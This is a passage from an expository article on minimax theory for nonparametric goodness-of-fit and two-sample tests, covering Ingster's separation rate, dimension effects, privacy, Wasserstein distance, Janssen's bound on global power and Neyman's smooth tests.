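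No test has higher guaranteed power than the sum-of-squares test. To show this, we can use a prior described by Krishnamurthy (2014) in *Summary of Ingster's and Suslina's Book*, which spreads the mean vector $\theta$ evenly over the sphere of radius $\rho$. Under this prior, the likelihood ratio is an increasing function of the length of $y$, so the sum-of-squares test is the best test against the mixture. Its power depends only on the length of $\theta$ and rises with it, so the test passes Lehmann's check and is exactly minimax. Random signs are not quite the hardest prior, but they give the right scale with much less work.

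With 10,000 coordinates and $n = 10{,}000$, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the critical scale is 0.1. At $\rho = 0.05$, the sum-of-squares test with level 0.05 has power 0.07, and the covariance bound shows that no test at that level can guarantee power above 0.09. The power of the sum-of-squares test rises to 0.18 at $\rho = 0.1$ and to 0.95 at $\rho = 0.22$. If the direction were known, a vector of length 0.033 could be detected with power 0.95. Detecting a vector that short without knowing its direction would take 44 times as many measurements of each coordinate.

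Estimating the vector is harder still. The estimate $y$ has an expected squared error of $d/n$, which is 1 here, so its typical error is about five times the smallest length the test can detect. This noise adds 1 to $\sum y_i^2$ on average, but the test can subtract that known amount, so only the random variation around it, about 0.014, limits detection. We can therefore be confident that $\theta$ is not zero while having almost no idea which way it points.

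### Why more data does not remove the need for smoothness

The critical radius grows with $d$, so with infinitely many coordinates no test works at any radius. This matters because a function or a density has infinitely many independent features, such as the strengths of its waves at every frequency. Ingster and Suslina credit Ibragimov and Khasminskii with proving that an unrestricted signal in white noise is undetectable at any $L_2$ distance, which is the square root of the integrated squared difference. They credit Burnashev with the proof for other distances of this type.

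The same thing happens with $n$ independent observations from a density, as in the example of Ermakov's waves. Random signs also show how rapid the fluctuations must be to defeat every test at a given $n$. Let the null be the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. Divide the interval into $k$ equal cells, and in each cell toss a coin to decide which half has density $1+\rho$ and which has density $1-\rho$. The $L_2$ distance from the uniform density is $\rho$, and the total variation distance is $\rho/2$. Repeating the random-sign calculation gives

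$$1+\chi^2 \le \exp\!\left(\frac{n^2\rho^4}{2k}\right),$$

which is the bound for normal coordinates with $k$ in place of $d$. Here, however, nothing limits the number of cells.

The test fails because too few cells contain two or more observations, and only those cells carry any information. The alternative leaves the total probability of each cell unchanged, and if a cell contains just one observation, the coin toss makes that observation equally likely to be in either half, exactly as under the null. Suppose there are a million observations and $10^{14}$ cells. The probability that some cell contains two or more observations is at most 0.005. Even if $\rho = 1$, so that half of every cell is empty and the total variation distance is 0.5, the two error probabilities of any test must add up to at least 0.995.

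A larger sample would reveal this particular alternative, but the set also contains alternatives with more cells. For fixed error targets, a test can detect alternatives with up to about $n^2$ cells, because pairs of observations then still fall in the same cell often enough. For any $n$, the set contains alternatives with more cells than that.

Still fewer cells are allowed if the errors must shrink exponentially with the sample size. Barron (1989), in *Uniformly Powerful Goodness of Fit Tests*, studied this requirement for alternatives at a fixed total variation distance from the null, measured on a partition of the sample space. The partition's *effective cardinality* is the number of cells that contain all but a negligible part of the null probability. If it is of larger order than $n$, no test can meet the requirement. With an unlimited choice of partitions, therefore, no sample size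 is sufficient by either standard.

### Ingster's rate

Smoothness conditions rule out alternatives that fluctuate strongly over very short distances. A density $f$ has *Hölder smoothness* $s$, for $s$ between 0 and 1, if

$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le M\|x-y\|^s$$

for all $x$ and $y$ and some fixed $M$. With $s=1$, this puts a limit on the slope. For larger $s$, a similar condition applies to the derivatives, so the density has to vary still more gently.

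Suppose the null is the uniform density on the unit cube in $q$ dimensions. Dividing each side of the cube into $\kappa$ equal parts gives $\kappa^q$ cells. Each alternative adds a smooth bump, partly positive and partly negative, to the uniform density in every cell, with a random sign. A bump of width $1/\kappa$ can have a height of at most about $\kappa^{-s}$ without breaking the smoothness condition, so the distance $\rho$ from the null is also at most about $\kappa^{-s}$. By the random-sign bound with $k = \kappa^q$, tests fail if $\rho$ is below about $\kappa^{q/4}/\sqrt n$.

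With wide cells, the bumps can be tall but are easy to detect. With narrow cells, the limit on their height becomes the stronger constraint. The hardest alternatives are in between, where

$$\kappa^{-s} = \frac{\kappa^{q/4}}{\sqrt n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \kappa = n^{2/(4s+q)} \quad\text{and}\quad \rho^* \asymp n^{-2s/(4s+q)}.$$

The symbol $\asymp$ means equality up to constant factors. Ingster proved this result in one dimension in 1987, and Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama (2016) extended it to any fixed dimension in *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality*. They use $L_2$ distance. The rate is the same for the integral of $|f-g|$, which is twice the total variation distance, as *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors* shows for $s$ up to 1.

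Arias-Castro and colleagues note that their arguments also apply to other null densities on the cube that stay above some positive constant. Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2019), in *Hypothesis Testing for Densities and High-Dimensional Multinomials*, derive rates specific to each null, including nulls with unbounded support.

A test that achieves Ingster's rate counts the observations in each of the $\kappa^q$ cells and adds up the squared differences from the expected counts. Replacing the observations by counts can hide a difference of about $\kappa^{-s}$, and random variation in the counts can hide a difference of about $\kappa^{q/4}/\sqrt n$. The best cell width balances these two differences, as it did for the hardest alternatives.

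With a million observations in ten dimensions and $s=1$, the recommended $\kappa$ is 7, which gives about 282 million cells, nearly all of them empty. The sum of squares depends only on the number of pairs of observations that share a cell. Under the null, this number has mean 1,770 and standard deviation 42. An alternative whose cell averages are at $L_2$ distance $\rho$ from uniform multiplies the mean by $1+\rho^2$. With $\rho=0.28$, there are about 139 extra pairs on average, and a test at level 0.05 has power of about 0.94.

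In one dimension, the constant in the rate is known for a related class of functions. As Ji and Nussbaum (2017), in *Sharp minimax adaptation over Sobolev ellipsoids in nonparametric testing*, explain, Ermakov found the exact limiting power at the critical radius for signals whose coefficients satisfy

$$\sum_j j^{2s}\theta_j^2 \le M.$$

This condition constrains smoothness on average instead of at every point. The best test gives more weight to the low-numbered coefficients. With $s=1$ and $M=1$, Ermakov's formula implies that a level of 0.05 and a power of 0.95 require a radius of about $2.1\,n^{-2/5}$ in large samples, which is 0.008 when $n$ is a million. The guaranteed power of every test falls to its level at radii of smaller order than $n^{-2/5}$, and the best test's miss probability tends to zero at radii of larger order.

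### Detection is easier than estimation

The best possible error in estimating a density of smoothness $s$ in $q$ dimensions is of order

$$n^{-s/(2s+q)},$$

which is always larger than the separation rate. The reason is the same as for normal coordinates. Estimating the contents of $\kappa^q$ cells produces an error of about $\sqrt{\kappa^q/n}$, whereas the random variation that can hide a difference from a test is only about $\kappa^{q/4}/\sqrt n$. A test can therefore use narrower cells than an estimator can, and lose less detail.

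A test loses this advantage if it first estimates the density and rejects only when the estimate is further from the null than its likely error. The table compares the two rates for $s=1$ and a million observations. It ignores constants, which can depend on the dimension, so the values are useful mainly for showing the trend.

| Dimension $q$ | Separation radius | Estimation error | Increase in data needed to halve the radius |
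|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 6 times |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 128 times |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times |

### The effect of dimension

In 100 dimensions, the radius is still 0.77 with a million observations, and halving it would take more data than anyone could collect. Testing remains easier than estimation, but the difference between their rates becomes small.

The exponent in Ingster's rate depends only on the ratio $s/q$. A density in ten dimensions would therefore need smoothness 10 for the radius to shrink as quickly as it does in one dimension with $s=1$, which requires only a bounded slope. Smoothness 10 limits how fast the ninth derivatives can change, an assumption that is hard to justify for most real data.

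Arias-Castro and colleagues also give a simple argument for the curse of dimensionality. In 100 dimensions, the central cube that covers the middle 80% of every axis has volume $0.8^{100}$, or about $2\times10^{-10}$. A million uniform observations will almost certainly all fall outside it, so no test can detect a difference between two densities inside it. This problem is less serious than it sounds, because two bounded densities that differ only there are also extremely close in total variation. The random-sign argument is stronger evidence, since its alternatives differ from the null throughout the unit cube.

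Many papers on comparing two samples nevertheless report that their tests detect departures of order $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension. Examples include tests that count how many of each observation's nearest neighbours come from the same sample. Arias-Castro and colleagues trace the discrepancy to the choice of alternatives. These results consider densities of the form

$$g = f + \delta_n h,$$

where the function $h$ stays fixed while its size $\delta_n$ shrinks. The test then only has to detect a departure whose shape does not become finer as the sample grows. In the minimax problem, the hardest shape depends on $n$, and for large samples it has many narrow bumps. Both results are correct, but the $1/\sqrt n$ rate does not mean that the test can detect every smooth alternative at that distance. Arias-Castro and colleagues find a fixed $h$ hard to justify when neither distribution is known.

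Comparing two samples is at least as hard as comparing one sample with a known null, because anyone who knows the null can simulate a second sample from it and apply a two-sample test. Ingster's lower bound therefore also holds for two-sample tests, with $n$ equal to the size of the smaller sample, and a test based on the differences between cell counts achieves this bound.

### Data with fewer effective dimensions

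Data with many coordinates often lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension. For example, each photograph of a rigid object contains thousands of pixel values, but in fixed lighting the photographs vary only with the position of the camera.

If both distributions lie on the same surface of dimension $q_0$, the separation rate is

$$n^{-2s/(4s+q_0)},$$

so the number of recorded coordinates does not affect the exponent. For 100 coordinates and a ten-dimensional surface, the radius in the table falls from 0.77 to 0.14. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that the cell-count test achieves this rate without knowing where the surface is. Only about $\kappa^{q_0}$ of the cells touch it, and the others stay empty in both samples and contribute nothing to the statistic.

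The test still has to use a cell width suited to $q_0$. The result also assumes that the two distributions share a surface. If they may lie on different surfaces, part of the problem is finding those surfaces, and Arias-Castro and colleagues expect the best tests to be more specialised.

### The price of not knowing the smoothness

The best cell width also depends on $s$, which an analyst rarely knows. The analyst can instead run the test at several widths, such as 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and reject the null if any of the results is extreme enough. But in 1996, Vladimir Spokoiny proved that no single test achieves Ingster's rate for every $s$ in a range, even in one dimension.

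The loss is small, however. As Ji and Nussbaum state the result, the best rate for unknown $s$ comes from replacing $n$ in Ingster's formula by

$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{\log\log n}} .$$

Ignoring constants, this means needing 1.6 times as much data when $n$ is a million and 1.8 times as much when $n$ is $10^{12}$.

The iterated logarithm comes from running roughly $\log n$ tests at once, one for each relevant cell width. Under the null, each standardised statistic is approximately standard normal, and the largest of $\log n$ independent standard normal variables is typically about $\sqrt{2\log\log n}$. The cutoff must rise to about that value to control the overall false-alarm rate, so a departure that shows up at only one width must be large enough to push that width's statistic above the cutoff.

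Estimation under squared error has no such penalty, since some estimators adapt to unknown smoothness over the same classes of signals without any loss in the rate or the constant. Testing incurs a loss even when $s$ is known and only the bound $M$ on the signal's roughness is unknown. Ji and Nussbaum prove that, at the critical radius, no single test has the smallest possible miss probability for two different values of $M$. The rate is unaffected, and the loss becomes negligible on a logarithmic scale at slightly larger radii.

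For samples in several dimensions, Arias-Castro and colleagues give a test that combines many cell widths and prove that it works at a radius larger than Ingster's by a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$. They expect a more careful version to reduce this factor. The test can also adapt to an unknown intrinsic dimension.

### Testing under a privacy guarantee

A hospital that compares two groups of patients may want to publish the result without revealing anything about an individual. *Differential privacy* makes this precise by requiring that replacing one person's record change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. Kim (2026), in *Sharp Minimax Rates for Smooth Two-Sample Testing under Central Differential Privacy*, found how this requirement changes the separation rate when a trusted organisation can use the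 raw data but publishes only the test's decision.

With at least $n$ observations in each sample, and $n\varepsilon \ge 1$, the critical radius is of the same order as the largest of four terms:

$$n^{-\frac{2s}{4s+q}}, \qquad (n\sqrt\varepsilon)^{-\frac{2s}{2s+q}}, \qquad (n^{3/2}\varepsilon)^{-\frac{2s}{4s+q}}, \qquad (n\varepsilon)^{-1}.$$

Ingster's rate appears on the left, and the other terms come from the privacy requirement. The test counts observations in cells and adds random noise to a statistic that no single record can change by more than a fixed amount. As $\varepsilon$ falls, the noise increases and the best cells become wider.

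A mild enough privacy requirement does not change the rate. With $s=1$ and a million observations in each sample, Ingster's term is the largest when $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.001 in one dimension, or above about 0.02 in ten dimensions. Ignoring constants, lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 in ten dimensions increases the radius from 0.14 to 0.18. Kim also shows that not knowing $s$ changes Ingster's term by the usual iterated logarithm and leaves the three privacy terms unchanged.

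### What the choice of distance changes

Removing a ball around the null requires choosing a distance, and that choice determines which departures a test is allowed to miss. Like Ermakov's waves, the unrestricted alternatives with many narrow cells are far from uniform in total variation but very close to uniform in Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance.

If the distance compares distribution functions instead of densities, Krishnamurthy, like Ingster and Suslina, reports a separation rate of $1/\sqrt n$ with no smoothness condition. The worst-case guarantee is much better, but only because rapid fluctuations no longer count as large departures.

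For normal coordinates, Ingster and Suslina identify where the change occurs. Suppose the distance multiplies coordinate $i$ by $i^{-r}$ before adding up the squares, so that high-numbered coordinates, which describe finer detail, count for less. Random signs on the first $D$ coordinates can hide a departure with an ordinary length of about $D^{1/4}/\sqrt n$. After the weighting, its length is about

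$$\frac{D^{1/4-r}}{\sqrt n}.$$

If $r$ is greater than 1/4, adding coordinates makes the expression smaller, and the rate is $1/\sqrt n$ without further restrictions. If $r$ is less than 1/4, adding coordinates makes it grow without limit, and unrestricted testing is impossible. Unrestricted testing is also impossible when $r$ is exactly 1/4. Comparing distribution functions corresponds to $r=1$, well within the range where the rate is $1/\sqrt n$.

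*Wasserstein distance* applies a similar idea in any number of dimensions. In its simplest form, it is the least average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving probability from one half of a cell to the other half covers only about $1/\kappa$, so alternatives with narrow cells are again close to the null. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Minimax Wasserstein Testing under Differential Privacy*, found the rate for distributions on the unit cube whose densities are bounded but need not be smooth. Without any privacy requirement, it is

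$$\rho^* \asymp \begin{cases} n^{-1/2}, & q<4,\\ n^{-1/2}(\log n)^{1/4}, & q=4,\\ n^{-2/q}, & q>4. \end{cases}$$

The random-sign argument accounts for the change at four dimensions. Bumps in $\kappa^q$ cells are undetectable up to a height of about $\kappa^{q/4}/\sqrt n$, and their Wasserstein distance from the null is that height multiplied by $1/\kappa$:

$$\frac{\kappa^{q/4-1}}{\sqrt n}.$$

Below four dimensions, the distance is largest for wide cells, which give $1/\sqrt n$. Above four, it increases as the cells get narrower, until the bumps reach a height of about 1 and any higher would make the density negative. This happens at $\kappa = n^{2/q}$, where the distance is $n^{-2/q}$. In exactly four dimensions, every cell width gives $1/\sqrt n$, and Lee and colleagues combine bumps of many widths to show that the logarithmic factor is unavoidable.

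In ten dimensions, halving the Wasserstein radius takes 32 times as much data, compared with 128 times for Ingster's radius with $s=1$. So high dimension remains a serious problem even when small movements of probability don't matter.

Other distances make testing harder. If the distance is the largest difference between two functions at any point, the alternative can be a single narrow spike in an unknown place. In one dimension, Ingster and Suslina give a rate that corresponds to

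$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{s/(2s+1)} ,$$

which is also the rate for estimating the function with error measured in the same way. Adding up small differences across many cells gives no advantage when the whole departure can be in one of them.

Unlike total variation, Wasserstein distance can be made arbitrarily large by moving a tiny amount of probability far enough. Lee and colleagues prove that testing in Wasserstein distance is therefore impossible on an unbounded space without further assumptions. As in Bahadur and Savage's problem, the reason is that a sample may well contain none of the rare, distant values. If the probability of values beyond a distance $r$ from the origin falls at least exponentially with $r$, testing is possible again, and the rates are the same as on a bounded space up to logarithmic factors.

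## 1990 to 2000: why every general-purpose test is weak in most directions

An *omnibus test* is one that should detect any departure from the null. The best-known example, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, compares distribution functions. For a uniform null on the interval from 0 to 1, it rejects when

$$\sqrt n\,\max_x |F_n(x) - x|$$

is too large, where $F_n(x)$ is the proportion of observations at or below $x$. In large samples the cutoff for level 0.05 is about 1.358. If the true distribution function differs from $x$ anywhere, the factor $\sqrt n$ eventually lifts the statistic above any cutoff, so the power against every fixed alternative approaches 1.

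Results at a given sample size are much less favourable. Inglot and Ledwina (1996), in *Asymptotic Optimality of Data-Driven Neyman's Tests for Uniformity*, cite simulations from 1977 to 1992 in which the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and the closely related Cramér-von Mises test often detected only a few kinds of departure in samples of moderate size. Theoretical work in the 1990s showed that every test has this weakness.

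### What Kolmogorov-Smirnov detects first

Consider two alternatives to the uniform density on the unit interval, each at total variation distance 0.01 from it. The first has density 1.02 on the lower half of the interval and 0.98 on the upper half. The second repeats that pattern inside each tenth of the interval, so it alternates between 1.02 and 0.98 across twenty equal pieces. With 10,000 observations, someone who knew which pattern to look for could test for it by counting the observations in the denser regions. At level 0.05, this test has power 0.64 against either alternative.

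The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test has power of about 0.43 against the first alternative and at most 0.07 against the second. The second alternative changes the distribution function by at most 0.001, while random variation in $F_n$ near the middle of the interval is about 0.005. The test eventually detects the second alternative, but its power stays below one half until the sample exceeds 500,000 observations.

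Milbrodt and Strasser (1990), in *On the asymptotic power of the two-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test*, used the curvature of the power function at the null to study which directions the test favours. The curvature measures how quickly power rises above the level as the alternative moves away from the null in a given direction. They split it into principal components, which rank the directions from most to least favoured. According to Inglot and Ledwina's summary of the results, the test favours very smooth departures, has its highest power in one direction, and has power close to the level in bad directions. Milbrodt and Strasser concluded that the test behaves much like a parametric test for a one-dimensional alternative.

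That one dimension is roughly a change in the median. *Tailor-made tests for goodness of fit to semiparametric hypotheses* (Bickel, Ritov and Stoker, 2006) likewise describes the test as powerful mainly when the probability that an observation falls below 1/2 is far from 1/2. The preference is stronger at small significance levels. *On preferences of general two-sided tests with applications to Kolmogorov–Smirnov-type tests* (Rahnenführer, 2003) proves under mild conditions that such tests act in only a single direction when the level is small. Klotz's *Asymptotic Efficiency of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test* finds that, as the level goes to zero, the two-sample version has the same efficiency as a median test against shifts of a symmetric distribution. For normal data this efficiency is $2/\pi$, the same as for the sign test.

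The preferences of the Cramér-von Mises test are easier to calculate. It averages the squared gap between $F_n(x)$ and $x$ instead of taking the largest gap, and its statistic is a weighted sum:

$$n\int_0^1 (F_n(x)-x)^2\,dx = \sum_{j=1}^\infty \frac{Z_j^2}{\pi^2 j^2}, \qquad Z_j = \sqrt{\frac2n}\sum_{i=1}^n \cos(\pi j X_i).$$

Under the null, each $Z_j$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the statistic has expected value 0.17. The test rejects at level 0.05 when the statistic exceeds about 0.46. A departure that shifts $Z_1$ by 2 raises the expected value by 0.41. Shifting $Z_{10}$ by 2 raises it by only 0.004, although a test based on $Z_{10}$ alone would detect that shift about half the time.

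Tests that use other weights are better at detecting other departures. *A New Approach to Tests and Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* points out that Kolmogorov-Smirnov confidence bands give little or no information about the tails of a distribution. *Goodness-of-fit tests via phi-divergences* studies a family of statistics that do best against differences in the tails, and warns that they may have no asymptotic power against many contiguous departures in the middle.

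### Janssen's limit on total power

Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, went beyond these examples and proved that no statistic can be sensitive to every departure from the null at once.

Write an alternative close to the uniform density as

$$1 + \frac{t}{\sqrt n}\,h(x), \qquad \int h = 0, \quad \int h^2 = 1.$$

The function $h$ is the *direction* of the departure, and $t$ is its distance from the null on the $1/\sqrt n$ scale. Two directions are orthogonal if $\int h_ih_j = 0$. The two patterns above are orthogonal departures with $t = 2$. In large samples, the best level-0.05 test for a known direction has power $\Phi(t-1.645)$, whatever the direction.

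Janssen first considers the large-sample limit of this problem. For orthogonal directions $h_1, h_2, \dots$, the data then contain independent normal variables $Z_1, Z_2, \dots$ with variance 1. They all have mean 0 under the null, and a departure of size $t$ in direction $h_i$ changes the mean of $Z_i$ to $t$. Take any test $\varphi$ whose false-alarm probability is $\alpha$, and let $\Delta_i$ be the largest difference between its power and $\alpha$, in either direction from the null along $h_i$, at any distance up to $K$. Janssen's lemma is

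$$\sum_i \Delta_i^2 \;\le\; \alpha(1-\alpha)\left(e^{K^2}-1\right).$$

The right side does not depend on the test or on the number of directions. It caps the sum of the squared power differences, so a larger difference in one direction leaves less for the others.

To prove the lemma, choose for each direction the distance $t_i$ at which the difference is largest, and subtract 1 from the likelihood ratio of that alternative to the null:

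$$f_i = \exp\!\left(t_iZ_i-\tfrac12t_i^2\right)-1 .$$

Under the null, $f_i$ has mean 0 and variance $e^{t_i^2}-1$. Different $f_i$ are independent because each depends on a different $Z_i$. As in the random-sign argument, the difference between power and level is a covariance under the null:

$$E_{t_ih_i}\varphi-\alpha = E_0[\varphi f_i] = \mathrm{Cov}_0(\varphi,f_i).$$

The test can therefore be expanded as

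$$\varphi-\alpha = \sum_i \beta_i f_i + r, \qquad \beta_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0(\varphi,f_i)}{\mathrm{Var}_0(f_i)},$$

where the remainder $r$ is uncorrelated with every $f_i$. The variances of uncorrelated terms add up, so the terms in the sum cannot have a larger total variance than the test itself:

$$\sum_i \frac{\Delta_i^2}{e^{t_i^2}-1} \;\le\; \mathrm{Var}_0(\varphi) \;\le\; \alpha-\alpha^2 .$$

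The last step holds because $\varphi$ lies between 0 and 1, so $\varphi^2 \le \varphi$. We can drop directions with $t_i=0$ because they contribute nothing. Since $t_i^2 \le K^2$, multiplying by $e^{K^2}-1$ gives the lemma.

### Counting the directions

At level 0.05 and $K=1$, the budget is

$$0.05\times0.95\times(e-1) = 0.082 .$$

Each direction in which the test has power of 0.15 or more uses at least $0.10^2 = 0.01$ of the budget, so the test can have that much power in at most 8 orthogonal directions. A test aimed at a single direction has power 0.26 there, which uses more than half of the budget.

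At $K=2$ the budget is 2.55. Power of 0.55 in a direction uses 0.25 of it, so a test can reach that power in at most 10 orthogonal directions. A test aimed at a single direction has power 0.64 there. The uniform density has infinitely many orthogonal departures of this size, and for any given test and any margin, however small, the power is within that margin of 0.05 in all but finitely many of them.

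The limit loosens quickly with distance. At $K=3$ the budget is 385, enough to allow power of 0.80 in more than 600 orthogonal directions. The lemma is informative about departures that even a test aimed at them detects only some of the time, but it is a weak constraint on power against larger ones.

Janssen also states the result for whole subspaces. For any $\varepsilon>0$ there is a finite-dimensional subspace $V$ such that power differs from $\alpha$ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every alternative orthogonal to $V$ and within distance $K$. The proof works with squared differences, and it gives

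$$\dim V - 1 \le \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)(e^{K^2}-1)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The published formula has $\varepsilon$ in the denominator instead of $\varepsilon^2$, which cannot be right. With $K=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.03$, it would limit the subspace to be removed to at most three dimensions. But the test that rejects for large values of $Z_1^2+\dots+Z_{10}^2$ has power 0.082 at distance 1 in every direction of a ten-dimensional space. Removing three dimensions leaves seven in which the power still exceeds the level, 0.05, by more than 0.03.

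### Why more observations do not help

Janssen shows that the limit can hold exactly at every sample size, not only in an idealised infinite sample. The sum of $n$ independent observations from the limiting normal model contains all the relevant information, and dividing it by $\sqrt n$ gives a single observation from the same model with every distance multiplied by $\sqrt n$. Testing against alternatives at distance $K/\sqrt n$ is therefore the same problem for every $n$. Each observation in this model is a random curve, but Janssen codes the curves one-to-one as real numbers, which turns the model into a family of continuous distributions on the real line.

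That family is artificial, but the same argument works for the ordinary densities $1+(t_i/\sqrt n)h_i(x)$. Let $L_i$ be the likelihood ratio of a sample of $n$ observations. For two orthogonal directions,

$$E_0[L_iL_j] = \left(1+\frac{t_it_j}{n}\int h_ih_j\right)^{\!n} = 1,$$

so $L_i-1$ and $L_j-1$ are uncorrelated. The variance of each is

$$\left(1+\frac{t_i^2}{n}\right)^{\!n}-1 \;\le\; e^{t_i^2}-1 .$$

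With 10,000 observations, no test at level 0.05 can detect more than ten orthogonal patterns whose densities are 1.02 and 0.98 with power 0.55 each. A million observations would make those patterns easy to detect, but the same limit would apply to patterns with densities 1.002 and 0.998.

Sample size does matter for a fixed departure, and Janssen measures its effect with the *level point*, the distance at which a test reaches a chosen power in a given direction. For any test and any factor $C$, there is a finite-dimensional subspace such that, in every direction orthogonal to it, the test's level point is at least $C$ times that of a two-sided test aimed in that direction. The test therefore needs at least $C^2$ times as many observations in those directions. The dimension of the subspace has a bound that is the same for all tests and sample sizes, but the bound can be enormous. For power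 of 0.95 and a factor of 2, the lemma allows up to about $10^{21}$ orthogonal exceptions, so the theorem does not show that practical tests are inefficient in nearly all the directions anyone would check.

### A limit for $M$ orthogonal alternatives

The lemma also gives a minimax bound. Suppose the alternative consists of $M$ orthogonal departures, all at distance $K$, and let $m$ be the minimum power of a test over them. Each contributes at least $(m-\alpha)^2$ to the sum if $m$ exceeds $\alpha$, so

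$$m \;\le\; \alpha+\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\left(e^{K^2}-1\right)}{M}} .$$

The chi-square argument with random signs gives the same bound when applied to an equal mixture of the $M$ alternatives. The mixture's chi-square divergence is $(e^{K^2}-1)/M$. Janssen notes that the bound is slightly sharper than Burnašev's 1979 bound, which in effect has ½ in place of $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$.

At level 0.05 and $K=2$, the minimum power is at most 0.10 over a thousand alternatives and at most 0.052 over a million. With infinitely many alternatives, the minimum power cannot exceed the level at any fixed distance. A test can therefore distinguish a set of departures from the null only if the set contains finitely many orthogonal departures of each size. Smoothness conditions make separation rates possible by excluding all but finitely many of these departures at each size.

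For finite $M$, the distance needs to grow only like $\sqrt{\log M}$, because $e^{K^2}$ must grow at least as fast as $M$. To guarantee power in *every* direction of a $d$-dimensional space, the distance must be of order $d^{1/4}$, which is the rate of the sum-of-squares test. Janssen expressed this rate in terms of level points in 2003. For power of 0.95 with 10,000 dimensions, that distance is about 22. If the departure must lie along one of 10,000 known orthogonal directions, a test based on the largest $Z_i$ needs a distance of only about 6.

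### Neyman's smooth tests

A statistician can spend the budget evenly on a chosen set of directions. Neyman proposed a way to do this in 1937, with alternatives of the form

$$\exp\!\Big(\sum_{j=1}^k\theta_j\phi_j(x)-c(\theta)\Big),$$

where $c(\theta)$ makes the total probability 1 and the $\phi_j$ are orthogonal polynomials of increasing degree. The first describes a shift towards one end of the interval, and the second a movement between the middle and the ends. The *smooth test* with $k$ components rejects when

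$$T_k = \sum_{j=1}^k\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_j(X_i)\Big)^{\!2}$$

is too large. Near the null, all directions built from the $k$ components have the same power, and orthogonal directions have power equal to the level. Milbrodt and Strasser recommended these tests to anyone who wants good performance on a particular finite-dimensional set of departures.

Every added component lowers the power in the directions already covered. The table gives large-sample power at level 0.05 and distance 2, next to an upper limit on the power any test can guarantee against $k$ orthogonal alternatives at that distance. The limit is the smaller of Janssen's bound and the power of an aimed test.

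| Components $k$ | Power of smooth test | Upper limit for any test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The smooth test falls short of the limit partly because it also covers both signs and all combinations of its components. If the signs are known and only one component can be affected, a test that rejects when the largest of ten components is large has power 0.32. The limit may also be higher than any test can reach.

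Bickel and colleagues describe chi-square tests with a growing number of cells as the extreme case of splitting power evenly among directions. Such tests have approximately equal power in all directions and can be minimax over smooth alternatives. But at distances of order $1/\sqrt n$, their power in any particular direction falls to the significance level, because a finite amount of power above that level is divided among infinitely many directions.

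### Letting the data choose the components

A poor choice of $k$ can greatly reduce the test's power. In 1994 Ledwina proposed choosing $k$ from the data. The *data-driven smooth test* fits the model for each $k$, subtracts a penalty of $\tfrac k2\log n$ from the maximised log likelihood, and applies the smooth test with the $k$ that gives the highest value. It is consistent against essentially any alternative.

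*Data-Driven Smooth Tests When the Hypothesis Is Composite* (Kallenberg and Ledwina, 1997) extended the method to nulls such as "normal with any mean and variance". In simulations with 50 observations and up to ten components, the test was often as powerful as the one with the best fixed $k$. It compared well even with specialised tests, including Gini's test of exponentiality and, for skewed alternatives, the Shapiro-Wilk test of normality.

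Theory supports the method at distances somewhat larger than $1/\sqrt n$. Inglot and Ledwina considered alternatives $1+n^{-\xi}g(x)$, where $g$ is a finite sum of cosine waves and $\xi$ is below ½, so the departure shrinks more slowly than a contiguous one. For a range of $\xi$ and every such $g$, if the significance level tends to zero at a matching rate, the test asymptotically needs no more observations than the most powerful test for that alternative. In *Vanishing shortcoming of data driven Neyman's tests*, Inglot, Kallenberg and Ledwina describe the test as efficient in infinitely many orthogonal directions, whereas the classical tests are efficient in only one.

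This does not contradict Janssen's lemma, because at these distances $K$ grows with the sample and the budget becomes unlimited. Closer to the null, the penalty is a disadvantage, because a second component enters only if its squared standardised value exceeds about $\log n$, which is 9.2 for 10,000 observations. This rarely happens under the null. Kallenberg and Ledwina's rule selected a single component in 96% of samples from an exponential null and 99% from a normal one.

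With 10,000 observations and a departure at distance 2 in the second direction, the rule includes the second component about 15% of the time. The test's power is about 0.19, compared with 0.52 for a two-sided test aimed at that direction. If the distance stays at 2 as $n$ grows, the threshold $\log n$ rises and the power falls to 0.05. Inglot and Ledwina acknowledge that the method reduces to the one-component test under contiguous alternatives. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test keeps some power in all of these directions, so Janssen considers it superior there by this standard.

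Kallenberg and Ledwina report that a lighter penalty lowers the power against smooth departures and raises it against rapidly oscillating ones. Janssen still thinks data-driven tests are worthwhile at ordinary significance levels, but would choose a selection rule that does not settle on one component under the null.

### Choosing what to miss

Janssen called the flat-power results "not surprising", since nobody can separate infinitely many parameters with finitely many observations. The practical advice is to find out which departures each test in a software package detects best, and then to choose one suited to the departures the experiment might produce. A test that is weak in most mathematical directions can still be good, because most of those directions are rapid oscillations that may be implausible or unimportant.

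Bickel and colleagues turn this advice into a method. They build a statistic from components aimed at the departures that matter most in a given scientific problem, and reserve some power for gross departures elsewhere. They find the cutoff with the bootstrap, which resamples or simulates data. Reserving this power can reduce power in the chosen direction only slightly. Suppose an analyst runs a one-sided test for a chosen direction at level 0.04 and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at level 0.01, and rejects the null if either test does. The overall level is at most 0.05, and the power at distance 2 in the chosen direction is at least 0.60, compared with 0.64 for the one-sided test alone at level 0.05.

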